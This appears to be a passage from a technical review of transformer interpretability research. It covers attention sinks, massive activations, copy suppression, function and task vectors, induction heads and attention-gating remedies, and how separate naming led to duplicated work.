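A text of three tokens in a model with three channels might have the rows (5, 0, 0), (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 5), each with a norm of 5. The squared singular values are then 40, 25 and 10, and the entropy is 1.40 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three rows.

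If only the first row grows, to (30, 0, 0), then M is 900 and R is 50. The second row has a cosine of 0.6 with the first, and the third is perpendicular to the first, so α = 25 × 0.36 / 50 = 0.18. By the theorem, σ₁² is at least 909, or 95.7% of the total of 950. The exact value is 909.2, and the entropy has fallen to 0.30 bits, although the other two rows haven't changed.

### Why the compression valley is not a further mechanism

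The next block in a model receives normalised rows rather than this raw table, and in the example normalisation gives all three rows the same length again. Ignoring learned scales, the entropy of the normalised table is 1.40 bits both before and after the first row grows. In a real model, a massive activation also turns the first row towards a fixed direction, but that changes only one row out of hundreds.

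The depth of the valley also depends on the length of the text, because each added token increases R but not M. With the values from LLaMA2-13B, and the median magnitude of 0.4 for every ordinary channel, the theorem guarantees that the largest component accounts for at least 96% of the total in a 100-token text, but only at least 40% in a 4,096-token text with the same massive activations.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared changes from one layer to the next and averaged the results across models. Changes in the BOS norm had a correlation of −0.9 with changes in entropy, and of 0.58 with changes in the sink rate one layer later. The −0.9 is close to what the arithmetic alone would produce, because the BOS row is part of the table from which they calculate entropy. The sink rate comes from attention weights, which the BOS norm doesn't determine, so the weaker correlation of 0.58 is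 more informative.

Their ablation in LLaMA3-8B is consistent with the same interpretation. Without the massive activation, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02. They also acknowledge that sinks sometimes persisted after an ablation removed the compression. The entropy valley follows mathematically from the row with the large norm, but a sink also depends on what the attention heads have learned.

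A simpler test is to leave the first token out of the measurement. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, did this for a closely related quantity, the share of variance along the direction in which activations vary most. Excluding the first token reduced this share from 97% to 3% in the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so nearly all the apparent compression in that model came from that token.

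In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the share stayed at 99.7% without the first token. That model probably has massive activations at later tokens too, which would leave one or more long rows in the table after the first is removed. The theorem covers only one such row, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that a few long rows would also confine most of the total to a few directions.

Normalisation may also explain why Skean and colleagues found only mild middle-layer changes in BERT. BERT normalises the output of each layer, which keeps any row from becoming hundreds of times longer than the rest. Skean and colleagues instead attributed the mild changes to BERT being trained to fill in missing words rather than predict the next one. They found pronounced changes in Mamba, a type of language model without attention heads, so such changes can't always depend on attention sinks.

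Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues give the valley a larger role. They propose that early layers mix information between tokens, middle layers compress it, and late layers refine it for prediction. In support, they report that simple classifiers work best on vectors from 25% to 75% of the way through the network, where entropy is low. However, *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) compared entropy and embedding quality more closely and found that the layer with the lowest entropy isn't the one with the best embeddings. Because one row can produce the whole drop in entropy, the drop is poor evidence that middle layers discard irrelevant detail, though they may well do so.

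### Growth of the weights during training

Merrill and colleagues studied norm growth over training time rather than over depth. They measured the weights in 104 saved copies of T5, a Google language model with 220 million parameters, and found that their norm grew with the square root of the number of training steps, so four times as many steps doubled it. The norm also grew in smaller models that the team trained, with both pre-norm and post-norm designs.

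The explanation they favour is geometric. If θ is the list of all weights and a training step adds δ to it, then

‖θ + δ‖² = ‖θ‖² + 2 θ·δ + ‖δ‖²

When the step is perpendicular to the weights, the middle term is zero and the squared norm grows by ‖δ‖². After t steps of equal length, the norm is about ‖δ‖√t. The norm would grow much faster if the steps pointed along the weights. In T5, the cosine between steps and weights rose to only about 0.15 and then fell towards zero, which supports the perpendicular account.

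Merrill and colleagues studied how larger weights affect a model's computations. If a head gives two tokens logits of 2 and 1, the first gets 73% of the attention. Multiplying both logits by 10 raises its share to more than 99.99%. As weights grow, attention therefore increasingly concentrates on the token with the highest logit, or is split evenly among tokens that tie for highest. In the team's small models, most heads attended either to a single position or to about 41, the average length of the text. Some of the single-position heads could have been attending to sinks, but the number of positions doesn't show which tokens those were.

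Even growth of this kind can't produce a massive activation by itself. A value counts as massive when it is large relative to the median, and enlarging all the weights together enlarges ordinary values too, so something else must enlarge the values in a few channels more than the rest.

A commenter on *Residual stream norms grow exponentially* raised a possible link between growth over training and growth over depth by posting Merrill and colleagues' paper. The reply was that the two were probably unrelated. One hint that they may be connected is that T5's weights grew faster in later layers, and the GPT2-XL weights that write to the residual stream are larger in later layers. Faster growth in later layers during training could produce this kind of pattern over depth. But these are different models, and neither study tracked both kinds of growth in the same model.

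### How a massive activation grows during training

McClendon and colleagues tracked massive activations over training. They restarted training a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, with and without weight decay. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the usual decreasing one. Weight decay therefore causes the decline in overall scale. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off without falling.

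Weight decay also limits the largest activation, and the researchers describe its peak as a balance between two forces. Training pushes the activation m up with a force of about k/m, where k is a constant, and weight decay pulls it down with a force of about λm. They are equal when

m = √(k/λ)

This matches the 1/√λ pattern in the measured peaks, but the researchers chose the k/m rule to fit that pattern. The formula therefore summarises the result but doesn't independently explain it.

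Before the peak, the weights that write the largest activation grew with the square root of training time, as T5's weights did. This is the closest link between weight growth and massive activations, but the shared curve can't show a common cause, because two different explanations lead to it. Merrill and colleagues attribute the growth to the ‖δ‖² term in the equation above and set θ·δ to zero. McClendon and colleagues drop ‖δ‖² as negligible and attribute the growth to steps that point partly along the weights.

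After the peak, the norm of the writing weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5, but the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2, so the activation itself shrank by about a fifth. McClendon and colleagues don't know why the activation per unit of weight fell.

Chance seems to decide which channels become massive. Three versions of Pythia-410m differed in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The three largest channels were 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. Random picks from 1,024 channels would overlap only about 3% of the time, so the lack of overlap is what we would expect if nothing in the design favoured particular channels. The layer where the activations first appeared and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds. Within a single trained model, though, the top three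 channels stayed the same across ten unrelated passages.

The norm of the sink token's row becomes concentrated in a few channels gradually during training. In Pythia-410m, the top three channels made up 55% of the squared norm at step 16,000 and 99% at step 143,000, when training ended. The calculation used for LLaMA2-13B therefore works for a finished model, but at step 16,000 the top three channels would have given only about 74% of the norm (√0.55). The total norm also declined after its peak, so the concentration was not just a transfer from the other channels to the top ones.

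Like the gradient damping that Chen, Lin and Yao describe, training seems to respond to the length of the whole row rather than to any one channel. McClendon and colleagues tested this by enlarging either the largest channel alone or the top 16 together, changing the row's root-mean-square value equally in both cases. Further training removed 73% of the excess when they enlarged one channel and 71% when they enlarged 16. They ran this test only on the 51-million-parameter model, so it doesn't settle what happens once three channels hold 99% of the squared norm.

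## Do other interpretability findings turn out to be duplicates?

Researchers have asked the same question about other parts of language models, with mixed answers. Two oddities in GPT-2 turned out to be the same behaviour, now called copy suppression. Function vectors and task vectors, two accounts of how a model stores a task, overlap but are probably not identical. The attention heads that produce function vectors are mostly different from the induction heads that an earlier theory credited with the same job. A failure on repeated words is a side effect of attention sinks.

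### Copy suppression

Some attention heads seem to make the correct next word less likely. Kevin Wang and colleagues found examples in GPT-2 small using sentences that name two people, repeat one of the names and stop where the other belongs. In one, John and Mary go to a store, and Mary hands some milk to someone the model should name as "John". Several heads raise the score for "John", but a few "negative" heads lower it. Other researchers had described anti-induction heads, which make a model less likely to continue a sequence that the text is repeating.

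McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained both by studying one GPT-2 head, L10H7. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that is already in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely.

In Wang's sentence, earlier heads predict "John", so L10H7 lowers the score for "John". In a repeated sequence, earlier heads predict the next token of the sequence, and L10H7 lowers that token's score too. The head looks harmful in these tests because copying happens to give the right answer in both. On ordinary text, it improves GPT-2's predictions overall.

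The first sign of a connection was that, across several models, heads that scored high on one test tended to score high on the other. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 ranked first on both. But the correlation includes only heads with positive scores on both tests, so it leaves out any head that shows one behaviour and the opposite of the other.

The weights give better evidence. For 84.7% of the tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, attending to the token makes it one of the ten whose scores L10H7 lowers most. For 95.7%, a query built from a predicted token matches that token's own key better than any other key. These calculations use idealised inputs, so McDougall and colleagues also tested the head on real text by removing everything it does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that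 lowers the score of the token it attends to. They then calculated

share explained = 1 − (change in predictions with only copy suppression left) / (change in predictions with the head's output replaced by its average)

Restricting both the head's attention and its output to copy suppression preserved 76.9% of the head's effect. Restricting only the attention preserved 95.2%, and restricting only the output preserved 81.1%, so most of what copy suppression leaves unexplained is in what the head writes. However, the attention restriction was fairly lenient, and a stricter one preserved less.

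The merger is therefore well supported for L10H7 but less certain elsewhere. In GPT-2 Medium, the attention test picked out two of the three most negative heads, and Pythia models showed weaker signs of copy suppression. The researchers didn't work out the mechanism in GPT-2 Medium or the Pythia models.

When researchers disable an important part of a model, later parts often compensate, which is called self-repair. The same study found at least two mechanisms behind it. Copy suppression produces some of the compensation automatically, because if nothing predicts "John", L10H7 has nothing to suppress. After the team disabled the three main heads that predict the name, two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the compensation. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which start to promote the name themselves.

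McDougall and colleagues didn't know why models learn copy suppression, but one of their guesses was that it corrects crude copying learned earlier. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, found that copying did come first in three Pythia models. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model chose the right name in only 31.7% of sentences like Wang's, worse than guessing between the two names. Some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it gave the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand training steps later, that head gave it 85%.

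Putting this head's final weights into the early model closed 35% of the gap between the early and final models' preference for the right name. In the two larger models, it closed 68% and 41%. Earlier suppression would thus have prevented much of the problem. The order fits the guess, but Dahiya and Blondin note that the training data might also produce it. They found a similar order in two GPT-2 training runs, where different heads did the suppressing, and they don't claim that all these models share one circuit.

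### Function vectors and task vectors

A language model given "hello → hallo; dog → Hund; cat →" can work out that it should translate into German. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning. In October 2023, two teams reported that the model condenses the examples into a single vector, which researchers can move to a prompt without examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) called it a task vector, and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) called it a function vector.

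| | Task vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|
| What the team reads | The whole residual stream at the last arrow, in one layer | The outputs of a few attention heads at the last token, added together |
| Prompts used | One set of examples followed by a dummy question | Many prompts for the same task, averaged |
| How the team inserts it | It replaces the arrow's vector in the same layer | They add it to the last token's vector, about a third of the way through the model |

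To choose the heads, Todd and colleagues gave the model examples with shuffled answers, which hide the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose:

effect of head a = P(right answer, with a replaced) − P(right answer, with a unchanged)

They averaged this effect over all tasks and kept the top heads, which were 10 of 448 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters). The same heads therefore serve every task, but their summed output differs by task.

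Task vectors preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that models reached with examples, compared with 10–20% for a prompt with neither examples nor a task vector. They could also override examples. When Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples of verbs being put into the past tense but inserted the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. On questions GPT-J could answer with examples, function vectors raised its accuracy without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%.

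Todd and colleagues called the task vector a "cousin" of their own finding. They also tried a simpler vector, the average residual stream of the last token, which reached only 9.5%. This was not a fair test of task vectors, because they added the average to the existing vector, whereas Hendel and colleagues replaced the existing vector.

The definitions suggest that a task vector contains much of the corresponding function vector. The residual stream is a running sum, so a task vector includes whatever the function-vector heads have written by the layer where it is read, plus everything else at that token. Subtracting those heads' outputs from a task vector and checking whether it still works would show how much the other contents matter.

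Later papers describe the relationship differently. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) lists the two as concurrent work, while *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) calls task vectors an "alternative account". The name is also confusing because "task vector" already meant the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that they were reusing the term. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) adds that methods now vary widely in where and how they extract task vectors.

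Newer work suggests that models represent a task in more than one way. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracted function vectors from written instructions as well as from examples, and found that the two kinds of vectors came from different, partly overlapping sets of components. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identified "lexical task heads", whose outputs translate into words that describe the task, such as "cities" when the task is to name a capital. On average, instructions and examples shared 73% of these heads.

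Yang and colleagues distinguish lexical task representations from function vectors, which often translate into possible answers instead, such as past-tense verbs for the past-tense task. Task vectors sometimes translate into descriptions, such as "English" for translation from French. A task vector may therefore combine both kinds of signal, in which case it would not be the same thing as a function vector.

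### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Before either vector was described, induction heads were the leading explanation of in-context learning. When a text contains "A B" and then "A" again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and makes the model more likely to predict B next. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. Todd and colleagues noticed that the heads they identified had attention patterns similar to those of induction heads, though not all of them behaved like induction heads on other repeated text.

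*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt scored every head on both behaviours and took the top 2% for each. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five.

This shows that the sets are different, but not that they are unrelated. In a model with 1,024 heads, each set has about 20 members, and two random sets of that size would share no heads about two-thirds of the time. The scores were also correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector score, so a looser cutoff would have produced more overlap.

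The ablations were more decisive. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads by replacing their outputs with averages, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy the most, but removing induction heads also did more damage than removing random ones. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads did only about as much damage as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. Most of the damage from removing induction heads had therefore come from heads that were also function-vector heads.

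The 2022 paper reached a different conclusion partly because it used "in-context learning" to mean something else, namely how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters. Model size also contributed to the difference, since the two types of head had similar effects on accuracy in the smallest model.

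Induction heads and function-vector heads are still connected in how they develop during training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads first scored high on induction, and their induction scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggested that learning induction may help heads learn function vectors later. They also considered whether function-vector heads might combine induction with another mechanism, but removing the function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which counts against this.

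Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested the stepping-stone idea by discouraging induction during training. Their method, HAPAX, ignores the model's errors on tokens it could have predicted by copying, which made up 31.7% of the training text. After 5,000 steps, the HAPAX model continued repeated random sequences correctly 13.3% of the time, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary model. Ignoring errors on the same number of randomly chosen tokens left accuracy at 93.5%, so the drop was due to which tokens HAPAX ignored.

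At the end of training, the HAPAX model scored 19.5% on 34 tasks that require more than copying, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. When the examples never contained the answer, it scored 22.1% against the ordinary model's 15.1%. Function-vector heads still formed and mattered. A strong induction stage is therefore unnecessary, but the HAPAX model had some induction heads, so a weak one may still help. The main comparison also used only one training run for each kind of model.

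*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked three models with about a billion parameters and found that many strong induction heads lose the induction pattern during training. A falling induction score therefore doesn't by itself show that a head is changing into a function-vector head.

How much a model relies on induction heads or function-vector heads also depends on how it is built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) studied models that duplicate layers during training or run the same layers several times. Removing the top induction heads reduced these models' accuracy on prompts with examples more than it reduced an ordinary model's, though function-vector heads still mattered.

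The label "induction head" may be too broad. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. Without the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied exactly.

### Repeated words and attention sinks

Language models asked to repeat one word many times often fail and drift into unrelated text. Earlier researchers had noticed that the repeated tokens' vectors come to resemble the BOS token's vector. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* traced the failure to the mechanism that creates attention sinks, which responds to the repeated tokens as it does to a first token. The paper proves that as the number of repetitions grows, any fixed text before them loses its influence, and the last repetition's vector approaches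 the one the token would have on its own.

Similar vectors and attention suggested the link, but the main evidence came from an intervention. Switching off the few neurons that give the BOS token its large norm also reduced the norms of the repeated tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, one of these neurons is neuron 7890, the amplifier that Li and colleagues also identified. Holding it at its ordinary level at every token after the first stopped the failure in the examples shown. Similar edits in three models changed scores on five standard benchmarks by less than two percentage points.

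The failure results from the sink mechanism, which normally works without causing it. The explanation is incomplete, because some words don't produce sinks when repeated, and the other models tested didn't identify first tokens the way LLaMA2's first attention layer does.

Two papers from 2026 support the link. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* inserted a different token near the start of a run of identical tokens. Sinks and massive activations appeared at the tokens before the change and faded after it, as expected if the mechanism responds to an unmixed value vector. The pattern was consistent in three of five models but less reliable in Mistral-7B and Pythia-1B. *Attention Needs to Focus* found that repeating a token in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM made the vectors' norms nearly equal at every position, so that every token behaved like a sink.

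Some effects of repetition don't belong in this group. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) studied how repeated text in a prompt affects a model's ability to retrieve information, and found a pattern that resembled attention sinks. But the pattern involved a block of text within the prompt instead of the first tokens, and the paper does not call it the same mechanism.

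## What has separate naming cost?

The clearest harm from the separate names is repeated work on a single remedy. Softmax forces a head to attend to something, so a designer can give it something harmless to attend to. Vig suggested this in 2019, and between July 2023 and August 2025 researchers produced five versions of it under five names: softmax-1, sink tokens, registers, explicit attention biases and learned sinks. Gated attention, which Bondarenko and colleagues proposed in June 2023, serves the same purpose in a different way.

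### Five versions of one formula

Suppose a head has an extra key k′ and value v′ that don't belong to any word in the text. Its output is then

output = (Σ_j e^(l_j) · v_j + e^(l′) · v′) / (Σ_j e^(l_j) + e^(l′)), with l′ = q · k′ / √d

Here l_j and v_j are the logit and value of visible token j, q is the current token's query, and d is the head's dimension. Without the two terms that contain l′, this is ordinary softmax attention. The remedies differ in which parts they hold constant and which the model learns.

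| Remedy | Extra logit l′ | Extra value v′ |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax-1 | Always 0 | Always 0 |
| Learned sink | One learned number per head | Always 0 |
| Explicit bias | Depends on the query and a learned key | Learned |
| Sink token | Depends on the query and the token's key | The token's value |
| Register | Depends on the query and the register's key | The register's value |

Evan Miller's softmax-1, proposed in July 2023, adds e⁰, or 1, to the softmax denominator. In GPT-OSS, OpenAI replaced this constant with a learned number for each head. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the learned number to softmax-1 and attention sinks, and explains that it lets a head attend to no token. *Heads of Security* (2026), which studies defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, gives the calculation in more detail. The model includes the sink in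 softmax, then discards the sink's share without increasing the other weights, which is the formula with v′ = 0.

When v′ is zero, the extra term can only shrink the head's output. If Z stands for Σ_j e^(l_j), then

output = g · (ordinary output), with g = Z / (Z + e^(l′)) = σ(log Z − l′)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Take the head from the earlier example, which finds nothing relevant and gives all 100 visible tokens a logit of −4. Z is about 1.83, so softmax-1 still lets through 65% of the output. A learned sink with a logit of 2 lets through 20%. With 1,000 such tokens, the figures rise to 95% and 71%, because irrelevant tokens add up.

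A learned sink is therefore a kind of gate whose setting depends on how well the query matches the available keys. Gated attention instead calculates the setting from the current token's vector, so adding more tokens doesn't by itself open the gate. Developers released models with each design in 2025, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers*, from ICML 2026, still says that there is no comprehensive analysis of how the two are related.

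Mingjie Sun and colleagues gave GPT-2 explicit biases that can do more than shrink the output, because v′ lets a head add a constant vector when it has no other output to add. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues point out that GPT-OSS has no v′, and hypothesise that it therefore still needs massive activations at the BOS token to supply a constant. However, the four-model comparison found none there.

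Sink tokens and registers are whole extra tokens, so every layer computes their keys and values from their rows in the residual stream. The keys and values of a sink token at the start of a text are the same for every text, but those of registers can change from image to image because registers can attend to image patches.

These remedies are similar, but their effects differ. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an August 2025 post about the research behind the term "attention sink", describes explicit biases as essentially the same approach as the lab's own learned sink token. But in GPT-2, only the biases removed massive activations. Among the lab's own models, a 160-million-parameter model trained with a sink token needed only that token in memory to handle long texts, whereas an ordinary model needed four initial tokens and a model with softmax-1 still needed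 several.

The name "attention sink" now has two meanings, which causes confusion. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) uses it for the learned term in the denominator, which is a remedy for what Xiao and colleagues called an attention sink. GPT-OSS has attention sinks in the newer sense because it was designed to avoid the kind Xiao and colleagues described.

### Gated attention before and after large-scale tests

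*Quantizable Transformers* describes the gate as a sigmoid function applied to the output of a small network G:

output = σ(G(x)) ⊙ softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In the simplest version, G is one linear layer per head, which adds less than 0.009% to BERT's parameters. The team trained models with and without gates, then rounded the models' weights and activations to 8 bits. The table gives perplexity for the language models and ImageNet accuracy for the vision transformer (ViT).

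| Model | Unrounded, standard | Unrounded, gated | 8-bit, standard | 8-bit, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 4.49 | 4.45 | 1,294 | 4.65 |
| OPT, 125 million parameters | 15.84 | 15.55 | 21.18 | 16.02 |
| OPT, 1.3 billion parameters | 12.13 | 12.21 | 989.6 | 29.95 |
| ViT | 80.75% | 81.01% | 69.24% | 79.82% |

The gate made rounding far less harmful, but it hardly changed the unrounded models and made the largest one slightly worse. Bondarenko and colleagues were cautious about claiming any general improvement and hadn't tested models above 1.3 billion parameters. They also tried clipped softmax, which stretches the attention weights slightly and sets the smallest ones to exactly zero. It worked well in BERT but raised the 8-bit perplexity of the small OPT model from 21.18 to 37.20.

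Two years later, *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared over 30 variants in models with up to 15 billion parameters. Zihan Qiu, the first author, later led the unified account of attention and residual sinks. The table shows results after training on 400 billion tokens. The last column gives the largest activation in each layer, averaged across layers.

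| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7% | 1,053 |
| Separate gate for each channel of each head | 5.761 | 4.8% | 94 |
| One gate per head | 5.792 | 7.3% | 98 |
| Same gates for all heads | 5.801 | 30.1% | 286 |
| Gate on value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7% | 125 |
| Fixed gate, the same for every text | 5.917 | 36.4% | 471 |
| Gate that can't go below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1% | 892 |

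The best gate also raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. Adding more experts (parallel feed-forward networks) used twice as many extra parameters but lowered perplexity only to 5.964. In another comparison, a gated model trained stably at a learning rate that made the ungated one fail. When models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens were extended to texts of 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on a long-text benchmark and the ungated model scored 31.7.

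Not all of the perplexity improvement comes from removing sinks. A gate that can't go below 0.5 can't switch a head off, and it left attention to the first token nearly unchanged, but it still produced almost half of the improvement (0.126 of 0.265). Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the non-linear step that the gate adds between two linear ones, which even a complete theory of attention sinks in 2023 would not have covered.

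The researchers conclude that massive activations aren't necessary for attention sinks, because the gates on value vectors remove massive activations while sinks persist. The result supports this conclusion, but the sinks did weaken, with attention to the first token falling from 46.7% to 29.7%.

The first large models with the gate, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, came out in September 2025, 27 months after Bondarenko and colleagues proposed it. Separate names probably explain little of that delay, because both groups call the method gated attention, and Qiu and colleagues describe the earlier method as the closest to their own. Developers had lacked a reason to use the gate in an expensive training run. Bondarenko and colleagues had shown that it made rounding easier. Qiu and colleagues later showed that it improved predictions and made training more stable, at a scale few groups can afford. Developers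 may still have overlooked the 2023 paper because its title presents it as work on quantisation, but there is no record of who read it.

### Which released models use gates or learned sinks

Gates have since become part of Alibaba's main model line. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) reports that the Qwen team used gated attention from Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8. These models apply softmax attention in only some of their layers. Qwen3-Next uses it in 12 of 48 layers and a form of linear attention in the rest. Trinity Large, by contrast, has gates in all 60 of its attention layers, according to Sebastian Raschka's *gated attention*.

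Other developers may have followed. *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (Raschka, 2026) lists "gated local/global attention" in Meta's 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open, and *LLM Architecture Gallery* (Raschka) lists gated attention in a November 2026 model released under an ERNIE 5.5 Flash licence. These short labels don't specify what the gates act on, so they may not be the same design.

Learned sinks have also spread beyond OpenAI. Su and colleagues list Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash alongside GPT-OSS as a model with a learned term in the softmax denominator.

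Neither remedy makes old measurements safe to reuse. *Before Attention Sinks Form* found that Qwen3.6, a gated model, repeatedly enters and leaves sink-like states from layer to layer. In GPT-OSS, half the layers attend only to the most recent 128 tokens, so zero attention to the first token in those layers may just mean that it is out of range.

### Other possible costs

For years, quantisation researchers dealt with the effects of outliers rather than their cause. *Quantizable Transformers* cites a dozen earlier attempts, most of which adapted the rounding, for example by storing some values at higher precision. This often made models slower or limited where the method would work. But these methods work on finished models, which most users can't afford to retrain.

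Knowing about sinks would not have solved the whole rounding problem either. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, rounding more than doubled perplexity even with gates. In their unified account, Qiu and colleagues show that rogue dimensions survive gated attention, so one remedy may not be enough. Their second gate, GatedNorm, reduced rogue dimensions too, and the resulting model lost only 1.2 points on average when they rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits.

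Measurement problems are better evidence of duplicated effort. Timkey and van Schijndel warned about cosine similarity in 2021, but other groups later had to work out similar distortions in the similarity between registers, the entropy of middle layers and the share of variance along one direction. Each group learned something specific to its own measure, though a routine check for large channels and high-norm tokens would have flagged all of these problems.

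Researchers also found the same channel twice. Mingjie Sun and colleagues note that in 2023 Zhao and colleagues identified an unusually large normalisation weight in channel 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, and that setting such weights to zero ruined the model. A year later, Mingjie Sun and colleagues found massive activations in the same channel and recognised the match, so the delay in connecting the two findings was short.

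The evidence that researchers misread attention maps is weaker. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that BERT had more heads than it needed, partly because many heads shared the same vertical stripes. If the stripes show that a head is idle, two heads could look identical on most texts and still do different work on the few texts that activate them. However, the team also had evidence from disabling heads.

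In vision models, people in different fields accepted different explanations of the same patches. *Quantizable Transformers* describes outliers on background patches in a ViT with only 22 million parameters. Heads in the next layer gave these patches most of their attention, and the patches had shorter value vectors than others, so Bondarenko and colleagues concluded that the heads were doing nothing. MIT HAN Lab's post instead repeats Darcet and colleagues' explanation that the patches are scratchpads. It cites Mingjie Sun and colleagues but doesn't mention their evidence that registers act as constants. The dispute over registers is unresolved, so separate naming has led to a one-sided account here, but not to a proven mistake.

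The split into separate literatures has also distorted accounts of the field's history. Su and colleagues' survey is a useful response to what they call fragmented research on attention sinks, but it describes a progression from using sinks in 2023, to explaining them from 2024, to systematically removing them from 2025. By mid-2023, Bondarenko and colleagues and Miller had both already proposed removing the cause.

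### What an early merger would have missed

Independent discovery also has value as replication. Clark et al. and Vig reached similar idle-head explanations by studying different models, without building on each other's results, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two papers from one research programme would be.

This defence works less well for the remedies. Mingjie Sun and colleagues cite both Miller and *Quantizable Transformers*, and OpenAI cites softmax-1 and attention sinks, so their versions can't count as independent confirmation. But they weren't simply wasted effort, because each tested a different choice of l′ and v′, which can affect whether massive activations form.

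Merging these phenomena early would also have been partly wrong. Bondarenko and colleagues came close to doing so in 2023, when they set out to solve the outlier problem entirely by changing attention. Kaul and colleagues' experiments and the four-model comparison later showed that some outlier channels remain when attention no longer needs a sink. Researchers who had already agreed on one phenomenon with one cause might have taken longer to look for these remaining outliers, or have dismissed them as a sign that the gate wasn't strong enough.

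The overall harm done by the separate names depends on what would have happened if everyone had used the same terms, which nobody has tested. GatedNorm offers a rough comparison, because the Qwen team proposed it after linking sinks and rogue dimensions. The paper came out in January 2026, and seven months later, in August, LMSYS was describing similar gating in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an early preview of the Qwen4 design. Gated attention took 27 months. But only four of those 27 months came after Qiu and colleagues' paper, and in both cases the team that ran the large tests also built the models. The speed of adoption seems to have depended more on who could test an idea at scale than on the names people used.

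## Which methods reliably detect a duplicate mechanism?

No method is reliable on its own. Literature searches can help researchers notice that two names might refer to one mechanism, but testing whether they do takes experiments or mathematics. Experiments on a single model can also mislead. Removing massive activations ended the attention sink in Llama-3-8B but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m, so testing only one of these models could have led to the wrong conclusion about the others.

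### Jingle and jangle

In 1904 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy, assuming that two things are the same because they share a name. In 1927 Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy, assuming that two things differ because their names differ. In interpretability, "null attention" and "attention sink" invite the jangle fallacy because they name the same phenomenon. "Task vector" invites the jingle fallacy because it means both a vector inside a running model and the difference between two sets of weights.

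According to *Beyond redundancy*, psychologists worry mostly about jangles, where one construct has two names, because standard statistics make redundancy fairly easy to detect. They pay less attention to jingles, where one name covers two constructs. Interpretability researchers who look for duplicates could acquire the same bias and merge distinct mechanisms.

Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement*, automated the search for both fallacies using text embeddings, which are vectors that a language model assigns to text so that similar meanings get similar vectors. They applied this method to a public collection of 4,452 personality statements, such as "follow a schedule". The statements form 459 scales, each meant to measure a trait, and the scales have 277 different labels in total.

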